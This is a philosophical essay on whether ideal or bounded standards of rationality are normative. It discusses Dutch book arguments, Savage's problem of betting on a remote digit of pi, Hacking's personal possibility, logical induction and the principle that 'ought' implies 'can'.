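If reasons and rationality can diverge in this way, it is unclear why anyone should be rational. One plausible requirement of rationality is to intend to do whatever you believe you ought to do. Suppose someone wrongly believes that he ought to fight a duel over an insult. If he does not intend to fight, he is irrational, but that hardly gives him a reason to fight. Niko Kolodny argued in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that there is no good general answer to why we should comply with such requirements, and concluded that rationality is not normative.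 In his view, it seems normative only because someone who violates a requirement of rationality is ignoring what looks to them like a reason.

In *Does rationality give us reasons?*, Broome (2005) thinks we plausibly ought to have the faculty of rationality because it is useful, but he finds no grounds for concluding that we have a reason to do each particular thing rationality requires. Similarly, a household has good reason to own a smoke alarm, even though the alarm sometimes goes off for burnt toast, when nobody has reason to leave the house.

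Other philosophers dispute Kolodny's conclusion. *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* (Bridges 2009) argues that Kolodny fails to explain why rationality would seem normative if it were not. According to a review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's *The Normativity of Rationality*, Kiesewetter finds it unclear what a requirement of rationality could be if we might have no reason to comply with it. He holds that being rational consists in responding correctly to the reasons available to you. On this view, the case of the man with the petrol presents no conflict to explain, because the fact about the bottle is a reason that is not available to him.

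The dispute matters for both ideal and bounded standards. If Kolodny is right, perfect coherence is merely a formal standard, like good form in basketball, so a defender of the ideal cannot dismiss bounded standards for being merely formal. If Kiesewetter is right, a standard of rationality must take account of what is available to the agent. Such a standard must certainly allow for missing information, but it is a further question whether it must also allow for consequences that the agent has no time to work out.

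### Meaning and sure loss

Even if some standard of choice has authority, someone still has to show which one. Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Moscati (2014), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on bounded rationality, survey the methods that philosophers and economists have used to do this, mostly in defence of the ideal.

Some authors appeal to the meaning of "preference". Donald Davidson compared preferring with being longer than. If stick A could be longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, it would be hard to say what measuring length meant. He concluded that we have to interpret preferences as transitive too. In the 1930s the economist Lionel Robbins had similarly argued that people's ability to rank their preferences is part of the idea of economic conduct, and that no experiment is needed to establish it.

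The argument that transitivity is part of what "preference" means leaves little room for criticizing people who violate it. On this view, someone whose choices go round in a circle has no preferences to criticize, just as someone who moves a rook diagonally is not playing chess. Davidson can allow lapses in a person who is mostly consistent, but then the meaning of the word requires only that people be mostly consistent. Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* bases a bounded standard on the similar idea that an agent must draw some of the inferences that follow from its beliefs to have beliefs at all, but need not draw all of them. This kind of argument therefore supports a bounded standard better than an ideal one, though the standard is so low that an agent could meet it and still choose very badly.

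A more popular argument is that incoherent agents expose themselves to a sure loss. Frank Ramsey pointed out in the 1920s that if someone's credences break the laws of probability, a clever opponent can offer them a set of bets that they will accept but that will lose them money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book.

Suppose that the farmer has a credence of 0.3 in rain tomorrow. Thunderstorms come easily to mind at this time of year, and the farmer has a credence of 0.4 in rain with thunder. This is incoherent, because it cannot rain with thunder without raining. Suppose also that the farmer will buy or sell a £1 ticket on any event at a price that matches the credence. A bookmaker sells the farmer a ticket for 40p that pays £1 if there is rain with thunder, and buys from the farmer, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if there is rain. The farmer is now 10p down, and the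 weather cannot make up the loss:

| Weather | Farmer wins on thunder | Farmer pays on rain | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain with thunder | £1 | £1 | −10p |
| Rain without thunder | 0 | £1 | −£1.10 |
| No rain | 0 | 0 | −10p |

Bets of this kind exist if and only if credences violate the axioms of probability. Someone with intransitive preferences can be exploited in a similar way. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, they will pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up with B again and less money.

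One objection is that the farmer can refuse to bet. Defenders reply that the loss only illustrates a deeper fault, valuing the same prospects in conflicting ways. Some also argue from accuracy instead of money, as Igor Douven explains in a commentary on Elqayam and Evans's paper. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. The person with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way, so they are closer to the truth.

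These arguments support only a requirement of coherence, and a farmer who is nearly certain of snow in July can be perfectly coherent. But they support requiring full coherence, because nothing in the table depends on whether the farmer notices that rain with thunder entails rain. The contestant who has ten seconds to factor 82,717 might have a credence of 0.5 that the number is prime. Anyone who knows that it is 181 × 457 can sell the contestant a 50p ticket that pays out only if the number is prime, and the ticket is certain to be worthless. Taken at face value, the argument supports requiring logical omniscience.

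The argument can also support a weaker, bounded standard, which would require agents to avoid only the sure losses that a bookmaker with no more time and computing power than they have could arrange. The farmer violates this standard, because anyone can see the mistake about thunder. The contestant might not violate it, because a bookmaker with the same ten seconds would not know whether to buy the ticket or sell it. The argument needs some restriction like this if it is to cover only losses the agent could have avoided.

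### Experts, principles and cases

Another way to find out how to choose well is to look at people who do. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues describe how this method led to opposite conclusions. Daniel Bernoulli cited the practice of businessmen, gamblers and insurers in favour of expected utility in the eighteenth century, and Condorcet cited the same kinds of people against it. Maurice Allais also argued against the theory, but from the practice of distinguished scientists who knew probability theory well.

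Expert practice could support a bounded standard, because experts also have limited time and memory. To use it this way, we have to know who the experts are and why they do well. A trader may have got rich by luck, or by a method other than the one the trader describes. To address both problems, we need a measure of success that does not come from the experts.

Many philosophers instead try to bring general principles and judgments about particular cases into agreement. Nelson Goodman wrote that in logic we change a rule if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied this method to ethics and called the result reflective equilibrium.

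Savage's reply to Allais is a famous case from decision theory. Allais had asked people to choose between gambles A and B, and then between C and D. Savage set the problem out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
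| Gamble D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C because the chances of winning are similar and D's prize is five times as large. These preferences conflict with Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence axiom. Tickets 12 to 100 should not affect either choice, because A and B give the same prize on those tickets, and so do C and D. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

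Savage had at first shared the common preferences. When he saw the problem in this form, he changed his mind about C and D, and considered that he had corrected an error. But he wrote that if people still had the conflicting preferences after thorough deliberation, they would have to abandon or modify his principle, because "that kind of discrepancy seems intolerable in a normative theory". His test gives weight to people's judgments without deriving the norm from their first reactions.

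In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen compared a theory of good reasoning to a grammar, which linguists construct from the sentences that native speakers accept. He argued that if the norms of reasoning are likewise constructed from the inferences that ordinary people accept on reflection, then people's underlying competence must match the norms, and their mistakes are only slips in applying that competence.

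His critics objected that people's judgments can be in equilibrium with bad rules. A gambler may believe that a run of heads makes tails more likely, accept every bet this belief implies, and feel no need to revise anything. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett proposed relying on experts' equilibrium instead, but Paul Thagard replied that this does not explain why experts deserve that authority or what to do when they disagree. In another commentary on Elqayam and Evans, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich add that if people's reasoning varies with education and culture, the method may justify many incompatible sets of rules.

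Wide reflective equilibrium is meant to improve on this by also considering scientific and philosophical theories, the goals of reasoning, and people's cognitive limits. This could support a bounded standard quite directly. Someone who accepts the sure-thing principle for a problem with 100 tickets might reasonably decline to apply it to a career decision with thousands of possible outcomes, after considering how long the calculation would take. A defender of the ideal can use the same method to argue that on reflection we count such a person as excusably mistaken, but the method does not settle which judgment to keep.

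### Success in reaching goals

Thagard proposed judging principles of reasoning partly by their efficacy, meaning how well following them promotes the goals of reasoning. He did not treat equilibrium as the goal, because a settled system of reasoning may still be a poor one. Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues call accounts of choice that use such tests "external performance" accounts, as opposed to accounts that test only whether an agent's preferences or beliefs fit together. The economist Nathan Berg, whose work they discuss, argues that there is no evidence of a close link between consistency and well-being. He adds that anyone who defends consistency on the grounds that inconsistent agents can lose money is already relying on an external test.

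Of the ways to justify a standard, appealing to success most naturally supports a bounded one. A rule's results include the time and effort of using it, so a quick rule can do better than an exact one, as it did for the farmer's neighbour. Success can also support the ideal standard, since an agent that could maximize expected utility with no time or effort would, by its own estimate, do at least as well as with any other rule.

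It is hard to say which goals count and over what range of situations a rule has to succeed. A rule that does well in one market may fail in another. Wade Hands, writing in the same journal issue, finds little evidence that people who use simple heuristics gain lasting advantages. Having a goal also does not always give someone a reason to act. An assassin's method may be the most efficient one available, but this shows only that the assassin should use it if the killing is worth doing.

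### A case against norms in psychology

Elqayam and Evans argue that psychologists studying how people think should do without norms, mainly because they have no good way of choosing between rival ones. The best-known example is a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, G, 3 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. By classical logic the answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would make the rule false. About 10 per cent of people give this answer.

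Wason concluded that people are illogical. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed instead that people look for the most informative evidence about whether one thing depends on another, and that the usual choices are rational by this standard. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people who gave the logical answer tended to have higher cognitive ability, and at the time took this as a sign that logic was the right norm. Elqayam and Evans read both sides as inferring what people ought to do from what people do. Oaksford and Chater started from what most people chose, Stanovich and West started from what an able minority chose, and they reached opposing norms.

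The objection to inferring "ought" from "is" is sound, but several commentators deny that norms need that inference. Ulrike Hahn, like Oaksford and Chater, says that the case for probability theory as a norm rests on Dutch book arguments, which do not depend on how many people obey it. The data help to settle what people are trying to do, which removes some of the rivalry between norms in Wason's puzzle. A and 7 are the right cards to choose if the task is to check a rule about four cards, but other choices may be better if the task is to learn about a wider pattern. Few people dispute both claims, and the disagreement is mostly about which task people take themselves to have.

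Vittorio Girotto gives cases with no rival norm. People who heard a list of 19 men's names and 20 women's names wrongly judged that there were more men. Others bet that two events would both happen when they could have bet on just one of them, which lowered their chance of winning and gained them nothing.

Elqayam and Evans criticize norms that are supposed to have unconditional value, but they don't object to studying how well people achieve their goals. Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels reply that this target is too narrow, since on some prominent theories a reasoning process is good because it achieves a goal, such as having true beliefs. Schurz (2011) similarly holds that norms of reasoning need justification, which comes mainly from their tendency to lead to the truth. If these critics are right, Elqayam and Evans still accept one kind of norm, the kind based on achieving goals, but call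 it something else.

Another exchange was about what counts as a norm. Theodora Achourioti, Andrew Fugard and Keith Stenning distinguish constitutive norms, which define an activity, from regulative norms, which guide how it is done. Someone who ignores the rules of chess is not playing chess, while someone who ignores traffic laws is still driving. The three argue that psychologists need both kinds to identify what a person is doing when reasoning. According to *Open Peer Commentary*, a college class's summary of the debate, Elqayam and Evans replied that constitutive rules are not normative, because they define what an activity is, not what anyone ought to do. This dispute is about the distinction between formal and authoritative standards, though the participants use different terms.

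Elqayam and Evans's argument is about how to do psychology, and they accept that teachers and therapists need norms. It leaves open whether some standard of choice is correct. But like Baron's argument for keeping norms separate from descriptions, it rules out calling people's shortcuts rational just because people use them.

### Four conditions for a bounded standard

A bounded standard must meet four conditions to be normative in more than a formal sense. In fairness, the ideal should have to meet them too.

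A standard is normative only if agents can violate it. If a standard treats every feature of an agent as a limit, including tiredness, haste and forgetfulness, then whatever the agent did was the best it could do. A bounded standard therefore has to treat only some features as limits, and its defenders need to justify which ones.

A normative standard must not be derived from how agents actually behave. For example, "choose as most people choose" is a standard that a minority violates, but it measures only how unusual a choice is.

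A normative standard needs a justification beyond the fact that agents can meet it. A school can make sure every pupil passes by lowering the pass mark, but this does not show that the pupils have learned enough. A standard could be justified because following it helps agents avoid detectable losses, because agents still endorse it after reflection, or because it helps them achieve their goals. A standard supported by all three reasons would have a better claim to being normative than one supported by only one.

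Finally, a normative standard must bear on what the agent has reason to do. If the facts alone determine what people have reason to do, as with the petrol in the bottle, then the contestant with ten seconds to factor 82,717 has reason to say "181 and 457", and the ideal standard identifies the right choice. If reasons must be ones the agent could discover and act on in the time available, the contestant has reason to try a few small divisors and perhaps guess, and the ideal standard describes what some other agent would have reason to do.

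## Limited information and limited computation

The farmer who loses a crop to rain lacks a fact about the weather, while the contestant with ten seconds to factor 82,717 lacks the result of a calculation. Expected utility theory evaluates the farmer's choice by the farmer's own credence of 0.3 in rain, so waiting is right even if it then rains. But it evaluates the contestant's answer by everything that follows from what the contestant knows, including what nobody could work out in ten seconds.

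*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we do not. If the output depends on a coin toss that we did not see, our uncertainty is empirical, and only an observation can remove it. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, and we have not done the same, our uncertainty is logical, and we could remove it just by thinking.

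A coherent agent can have empirical uncertainty but not logical uncertainty. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That is a truth of arithmetic, so it follows from any other truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent has at least as much credence in a consequence as in the belief it follows from, so the agent must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

### A bet on a digit of π

Leonard Savage raised his worry about betting on a remote digit of π in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Suppose that naming the right digit wins a prize with a utility of 10, and a wrong answer wins nothing. Someone with no idea what the digit is has a credence of 0.1 in each possibility, so a guess is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Computing the digit first is worth 10 − c, where c is the utility lost by computing, so it is better than guessing only if c is less than 9. If c is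 9.5, computing still yields a net gain of 0.5, but guessing does better on average.

This reasoning is sensible, but the ideal theory does not permit it. Nine of the ten possible answers contradict arithmetic, so a credence of 0.1 in each is incoherent. The theory requires the person to be certain of the right digit, and a person with that certainty could name the digit and collect the full 10 without computing anything.

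### Why a cost of thinking does not fit

An obvious remedy is to count calculating as one more option, with its own cost. An exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why this fails. An agent can turn left, turn right, or sit down to calculate the expected utility of each and then take the better one. The agent's credences and utilities already determine both expected utilities, and a coherent agent is certain which is greater. If calculating costs c, then

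EU(calculate) = max(EU(left), EU(right)) − c

which is lower than the expected utility of the better turn whenever c is above zero. The farmer who calculated at a cost of 0.5, for example, ended up with less than either option was worth without calculating. An agent that conforms to the theory never does best by calculating.

A coherent agent already knows the result of every calculation, so it gains nothing from calculating, but it can gain from new information. Suppose the farmer can consult a perfectly reliable weather forecast, and will harvest today if it predicts rain and wait otherwise. Before the farmer looks, this plan is worth 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8, which is 1.8 more than waiting without a forecast, so the farmer should be willing to pay up to 1.8 for the forecast. The forecast is valuable because the farmer doesn't know whether it will predict rain and would act differently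 if it did.

If we add a cost of thinking and change nothing else, the theory still gives thinking no benefit. Thinking can benefit only an agent who is uncertain what the result will be, and coherence forbids that uncertainty. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, as he was "inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". The left-or-right case supports his suspicion about any theory that keeps coherence in full. The axioms require the person betting on π to be certain of the digit, which leaves them no reason to compute it. A theory with a weaker requirement than coherence might avoid the problem.

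### The argument from parity

One argument for a weaker requirement starts from the allowance that the ideal theory already makes for missing information:

1. The standard for judging a choice depends on the information available to the agent.
2. It does so because agents cannot use information they lack.
3. Agents are equally unable to use the results of deductions they have not made.
4. So the standard should also depend on which deductions the agent has been able to make.

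Some philosophers reject the starting point. They think that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, known or unknown, so the farmer ought to have harvested before the rain. This view treats missing facts and missing deductions alike, by allowing for neither. But a defender of expected utility cannot adopt it, because it makes actual utility the standard. It also has trouble with hedging. Suppose the farmer can cover part of the field:

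| | Rain (0.3) | Dry (0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest today | 6 | 7 | 6.7 |
| Wait a day | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |
| Cover part of the field | 5 | 9 | 7.8 |

A farmer who does not know whether it will rain would be sensible to cover part of the field, even though harvesting is better if it rains and waiting is better if it does not.

The same pattern arises in arithmetic. Suppose someone can either take £5 for certain or bet on whether a remote digit of π is odd or even, and a winning bet pays £8. One of the two bets is sure to pay more than £5. But a person who has no time to compute the digit, and no idea whether it is odd, would be wise to take the £5, because each bet is worth only £4 on average. The argument from parity is attractive mainly because it is hard to see why hedging should be reasonable for the farmer but unreasonable here.

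### Why the ideal does not require knowing all the facts

The argument's most disputed step is its explanation of why standards depend on information. Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* defends standards of belief that no human can meet. Carr considers the objection that if being unable to meet a standard is no excuse for failing it, the ideal should require us to be certain of every truth, including truths about tomorrow's weather. She gives two explanations of why it does not, and neither appeals to what agents can do.

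One of them is open to internalists, who hold that whether an agent is rational depends only on what is internal to the agent. Two farmers in different valleys could have exactly the same evidence, beliefs and desires, even though it will rain tomorrow in only one of the valleys. For an internalist they are equally rational, so rationality cannot require each of them to know the weather. It can still require logical omniscience, because the same things follow from the farmers' beliefs in both valleys, and 82,717 has the same factors in both.

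Internalists can therefore consistently require logical omniscience without requiring factual omniscience. But they can just as consistently accept a bounded standard, since an agent's memory and speed of thought are internal too. They also need to explain why only internal matters count. If the explanation is that agents can respond only to what is accessible to them, the argument from parity applies again, because the result of a long calculation seems no more accessible than tomorrow's weather.

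Carr's other explanation is that a norm of believing every truth defeats itself. Suppose it will rain tomorrow and you are uncertain whether it will. The norm requires you to believe both of these truths. But once you fully believe that it will rain, you are no longer uncertain, so your belief that you are uncertain is false. We might instead require you to be omniscient without requiring you to believe everything that is true as things stand. You would then have to believe that you are omniscient, which is false as things stand. Logical truths do not cause this problem because they don't depend on what you believe.

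This is a good reason to reject a norm of believing every truth, but it doesn't explain why we excuse the farmer. That norm defeats itself because some truths are about your own beliefs. A norm that required certainty only about the weather would not defeat itself, because the farmer's beliefs don't change the weather. Yet hardly anyone thinks the farmer is irrational for not knowing whether it will rain.

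A better reply for a defender of the ideal is that rationality means responding correctly to one's evidence. The farmer's evidence leaves open whether it will rain, but the contestant's evidence settles what the factors are. On this view, the standard for judging a choice is the information the agent has. Applying that standard does not excuse the agent for lacking information, and the agent's ability to process the information is irrelevant.

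The ideal theory's requirement of perfect memory fits this reply. People who have forgotten what they ate for dinner last Monday cannot use that information, just like people who never had it. If the theory depended on information only because agents cannot use what they lack, it would treat forgotten information as missing rather than require agents to remember it.

Critics can respond that the treatment of memory is another fault in the theory. Many people think that forgetting is not irrational, because it is inevitable, and Carr agrees that we should not dismiss such intuitions. The two sides disagree about whether the standard is supposed to measure how well the evidence supports a choice or how well the agent used what it had. The argument from parity is convincing only to people who already lean towards the second view.

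### Deductions as something to learn

One can also dispute whether missing deductions are really like missing information, since the contestant already has everything needed to find the factors, while no amount of thinking would tell the farmer whether it will rain. But this difference concerns where the answer would come from, and both agents have the same practical problem, which is that they can't get the answer before choosing. The farmer would have to wait until tomorrow, and the contestant would need an afternoon with a pencil.

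Scientists also treat new deductions much as they treat new observations. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Mercury, whose orbit shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Astronomers had known this for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity predicts the shift. Physicists took his deduction as strong evidence for the theory. An ideal agent could not have gained confidence from it, because it would have considered every hypothesis and all its consequences from the start.

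If the argument works, it supports a standard that depends on which deductions the agent could have made with reasonable effort. We would criticize a farmer who did not bother to look up at a black sky, so by parity we can also criticize people who neglect easy deductions. Suppose someone believes that the key is in the coat or the car, and that it is not in the coat, but never concludes that it is in the car. A standard that treated every deduction an agent has not made as unavailable would be too lenient, because we could not criticize this person at all. To apply the standard of reasonable effort, we need to know which deductions it covers, and what credences the agent should have before making the others.

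### Good's accomplice

As Garrabrant and colleagues recount, the statistician I. J. Good recognized by 1950 that coherence requires logical omniscience, and proposed a weaker condition for limited reasoners, roughly that an implication constrains an agent's credences only once the agent has established it. The contestant may have a credence of 0.5 that 82,717 is prime, but must lower it to zero on finding a factor. Good later called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic". In his chess example, the probability that a move will win can rise or fall as a player analyses the position, although nothing on the board has changed.

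Good also suggested a way to keep full coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replaced the question about a necessary truth with a question about an accomplice who knows the answer but reveals only part of what they know. Suppose the accomplice has written a digit on a card without saying where it came from. You can coherently have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, because logic and arithmetic alone don't determine which digit the accomplice wrote.

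This gives an agent a standard at any moment, since all the usual rules apply to its credences about the card. But Savage's bet is on π. Suppose you become certain that the accomplice has correctly written down the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, it follows from your beliefs that the card has a 7 on it, so coherence requires you to be certain of that too. You can remain coherently uncertain only if you ignore what you know about the connection between the card and π. The accomplice story shows how an agent could reason with a credence of 0.1, but not why the agent may ignore that connection.

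### Hacking's personal possibility

In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that Savage's question about remote digits of π applies to everything that follows from a person's beliefs. Hacking replaced the logical possibility in the usual probability axioms with personal possibility. Roughly, something is personally possible for an agent if the agent does not know it to be false. He used "know" in a realistic sense, in which a person can know A, and know that A implies B, but not know B because they have never put the two together.

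For the person betting on π, all ten digits are personally possible, so a credence of 0.1 in each is now acceptable. The Dutch book argument becomes weaker in the same way and now applies only to credences that lead to a loss in every case the agent has not ruled out. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can still take the person's money, but for all the person knew, they could have won the bet.

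On this approach, thinking can have a benefit. The person has a credence of 0.1 in each possible result of the computation and would win 10 whatever the result, so computing is worth 10 − c and guessing is worth 1, as common sense suggested. Partial results have value too. If a shortcut revealed only whether the digit is odd or even, five possibilities would remain, each with a credence of 0.2. A guess would then be worth 2 instead of 1, so the shortcut is worth taking if it costs less than 1. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, builds on Hacking's idea to develop a version of Bayesian theory for agents who do not know all of logic, with norms for their credences at a given time and an account of how to update those credences when they learn a logical fact.

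Hacking's revision therefore gives real agents a standard that applies at a given moment and that they can violate. The farmer discussed earlier has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.4 in rain with thunder. These credences are still incoherent if the farmer knows that it cannot rain with thunder without raining. But if the farmer has never noticed this, "rain with thunder but no rain" is personally possible. The farmer could then meet the standard by giving that possibility a credence of 0.1, with 0.3 for both "rain" and "rain with thunder" being true and 0.6 for neither.

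The result seems too lenient, because the farmer could have noticed the mistake in a second. Hacking's standard depends on what agents have worked out, so an agent who never thinks has few ways to violate it. The argument from parity instead supported a standard that depends on what agents could reasonably have worked out.

The standard also permits strange credences. Someone who knows nothing about the digit could have a credence of 0.91 that it is a 7 and 0.01 for each of the other nine digits, since these add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues complain more generally that proposals which relax coherence until the agent has proved an implication do not determine what its credences should be before the proof.

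### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction to fill this gap. They imagine a reasoner who assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical statements and revises them every day. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved theorems. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's task is to assign high probabilities to statements that will eventually be proved, and low probabilities to those that will be disproved, long before the proofs are found.

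To define success at this task, they treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.4 means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 40 cents. A trader is a strategy that chooses what to buy and sell each day based on that day's prices and all earlier ones. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time can exploit its prices. A trader runs in polynomial time, a standard definition of efficient computation, if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

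Suppose a statement costs 40 cents and its double negation, "it is not the case that it is not the case that ...", costs 50 cents. A simple trader buys a tenth of a share in the statement for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share in the double negation for 5 cents. The two statements are either both true or both false, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 1 cent. If the price gap never closed, the trader could do this every day and its profits would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices for the two statements must therefore converge to each other.

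The same approach determines what to believe about π. Suppose a series of digits is so remote that no trader can compute them by the day their prices appear, and that there is no efficient way to predict them. If the reasoner kept pricing "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could keep selling such shares, waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones to limit its risk. About a tenth of the digits would be 7s, so the trader would gain about 10 cents a share on average. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, which means this standard eventually requires the credence of 0.1 for each digit that Hacking's standard only permitted.

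Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can meet their criterion. They require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys a share at one price and sells it at a higher one must do neither at some price in between. The algorithm combines more and more traders into a single "supertrader" and searches each day for prices that it cannot profit from. They derive many other signs of good reasoning, including coherence in the limit, from this one criterion.

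The criterion is a weaker form of the Dutch book argument, in which bookmakers can use only efficient strategies. To withstand every such bookmaker, the algorithm has to take account of more and more of them. This requires far more computation than any one bookmaker uses, so a contestant with ten seconds cannot use the method.

Logical induction also does not settle Savage's question about when thinking is worth the effort. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not decide what to reason about, and they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It does show that an algorithm can represent uncertainty about mathematics in a principled way without contradiction, which removes one reason to expect a paradox. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one way to assign probabilities to unproved statements.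 It suggests using the method for programs that must predict another program's behavior while they are still searching for a proof.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

The logical induction criterion cannot be used to judge a real agent's beliefs at a given moment, or even over a lifetime, because it applies to an infinite sequence of prices. A trader exploits the market only by making unlimited profits over an infinite future. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on any finite number of days. A reasoner could therefore spend its first million days certain that a digit is 7 and equally certain that it is 8, and still meet the criterion.

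A recent theorem shows why it is hard to do better while keeping full coherence. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that no computer program, even with unlimited time and memory, can calculate probabilities for statements of arithmetic if those probabilities must meet two conditions. The first is that every statement that follows from the Peano axioms has probability 1. The second is that when the axioms rule out two statements both being true, the probability that either is true equals the sum of their probabilities.

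To see why, suppose that a program could. We could then go through the statements of arithmetic one by one, accepting either each statement or its negation, so that everything accepted so far had a positive probability of being true together. At least one of the two would always meet this condition, and we could use the program to find it. This would give us a mechanical procedure for deciding every statement of arithmetic consistently with the axioms, which Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness implies is impossible. Cherniak had concluded that the perfect logician would have to outdo any computer, and this theorem extends his point from logic to credences.

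Mercier and colleagues also show that a program can approach such probabilities by producing, for each statement, a series of estimates that eventually settles on the right value. The prices of a logical inductor do the same. But the program never indicates how close the current estimate is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They write that "for finite beings like us, a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on methods that are exactly right only for infinitely large samples, but they usually have some guarantee of how quickly the errors shrink. The program's estimates have no such guarantee, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their own bounds on the speed of learning are poor.

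Mercier and colleagues suggest a possible middle ground, which requires only that, at any given moment, an agent who has learned A and that A implies B should be certain of B. The person looking for the key would violate this standard, but the contestant, who never learned the steps that lead to the factors, would not. This standard is stricter than Hacking's, which permits people to miss even a single step. But someone who had learned a thousand implications, each leading to the next, would have to be certain of the last conclusion at once, however long it takes to follow the chain.

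## "Ought implies can" and standards no one can meet

A natural complaint about the ideal theory is that nobody can be under an obligation to do the impossible. Philosophers trace this thought to Immanuel Kant and call it the principle that "ought" implies "can": an agent ought to do something only if the agent is able to do it. The principle gives critics of the ideal a short argument:

1. If an agent ought to meet a standard, the agent can meet it.
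2. No human can meet the ideal standard of coherence.
3. So it is not true that any human ought to meet it.

If the argument works, it shows that people are not obliged to meet the ideal, but it doesn't establish what standard they should meet instead. Even someone who thinks there is no correct standard of choice could accept it. The argument is also valid only if "can" means the same thing in both premises, and it is hard to find one meaning that makes both true.

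### Lifting a truck

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates "ought implies can" with an example in which a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth is standing nearby. Few people would say that Beth ought to lift the truck, because she can't. She ought to phone for help, or comfort him. In 1982 Paul Thagard applied the same idea to thinking when he wrote that principles of reasoning should not demand more than general human psychological abilities allow.

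Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, argues that "ought" implies "can" because obligations correspond to reasons for action, and reasons for action correspond to actions the agent could perform. An agent could perform an action only if the agent has both the ability and the opportunity. A strong swimmer in a desert has the ability to swim but not the opportunity. Vranas's principle applies to an agent at a particular time, so an obligation can lapse when the opportunity passes.

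Not everyone agrees that an obligation lapses when a person cannot meet it. The philosopher Richard Feldman points out that people who have run out of money are still obligated to pay their mortgages. Vranas's *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* lists nine recent works that object to principles like "ought implies can". Some of them report experiments in which many participants said that a man ought to keep a promise he could no longer keep, especially if his inability was his own fault.

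### Beliefs that nobody chooses

The principle fits belief less well than action. A farmer can decide to harvest a field but can't decide to believe that it will rain. As Altschul explains, the philosopher William Alston used the principle to argue that having a justified belief cannot be a matter of doing one's duty, because we lack enough voluntary control over our beliefs. This conclusion would count against bounded standards as much as the ideal, because people don't choose even the beliefs that are easy to reach.

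Feldman replied that some "oughts" come with a role and do not depend on ability. Teachers ought to explain things clearly even if they are hopeless at it, and likewise believers ought to follow the evidence. Altschul criticizes this account and suggests instead that we are responsible for the activities that influence our beliefs, such as looking for evidence, even if we are not responsible for the beliefs themselves.

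In *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, Carr discusses a case of more severe inability. People with somatoparaphrenia have the delusion that one of their own limbs belongs to someone else. When they see proof that the limb is theirs, they invent elaborate stories about whose it is. It seems that these patients cannot form a rational belief about the limb, yet their belief is about as clear an example of irrationality as there is. If so, they ought to believe something that they in some sense can't believe.

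Carr does not think that this refutes every version of the principle. The patients know what a limb is and what it is for something to be their own, and they can point at the limb and think "this". So they have all the ingredients of the thought "this is my limb", and in that sense they can believe it. But a critic of the ideal cannot rely on such a lenient sense of "can", because in that sense the contestant with ten seconds to factor 82,717 can also believe that the factors are 181 and 457.

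### Evaluation and command

Feldman and Earl Conee argued that the justified attitude is the one that fits a person's evidence, even if forming it is beyond the person's normal limits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Belinda, whose evidence shows that her son is guilty of a crime but is so distressing that she can't assess it properly. According to Feldman and Conee, her evidence still justifies believing that he is guilty.

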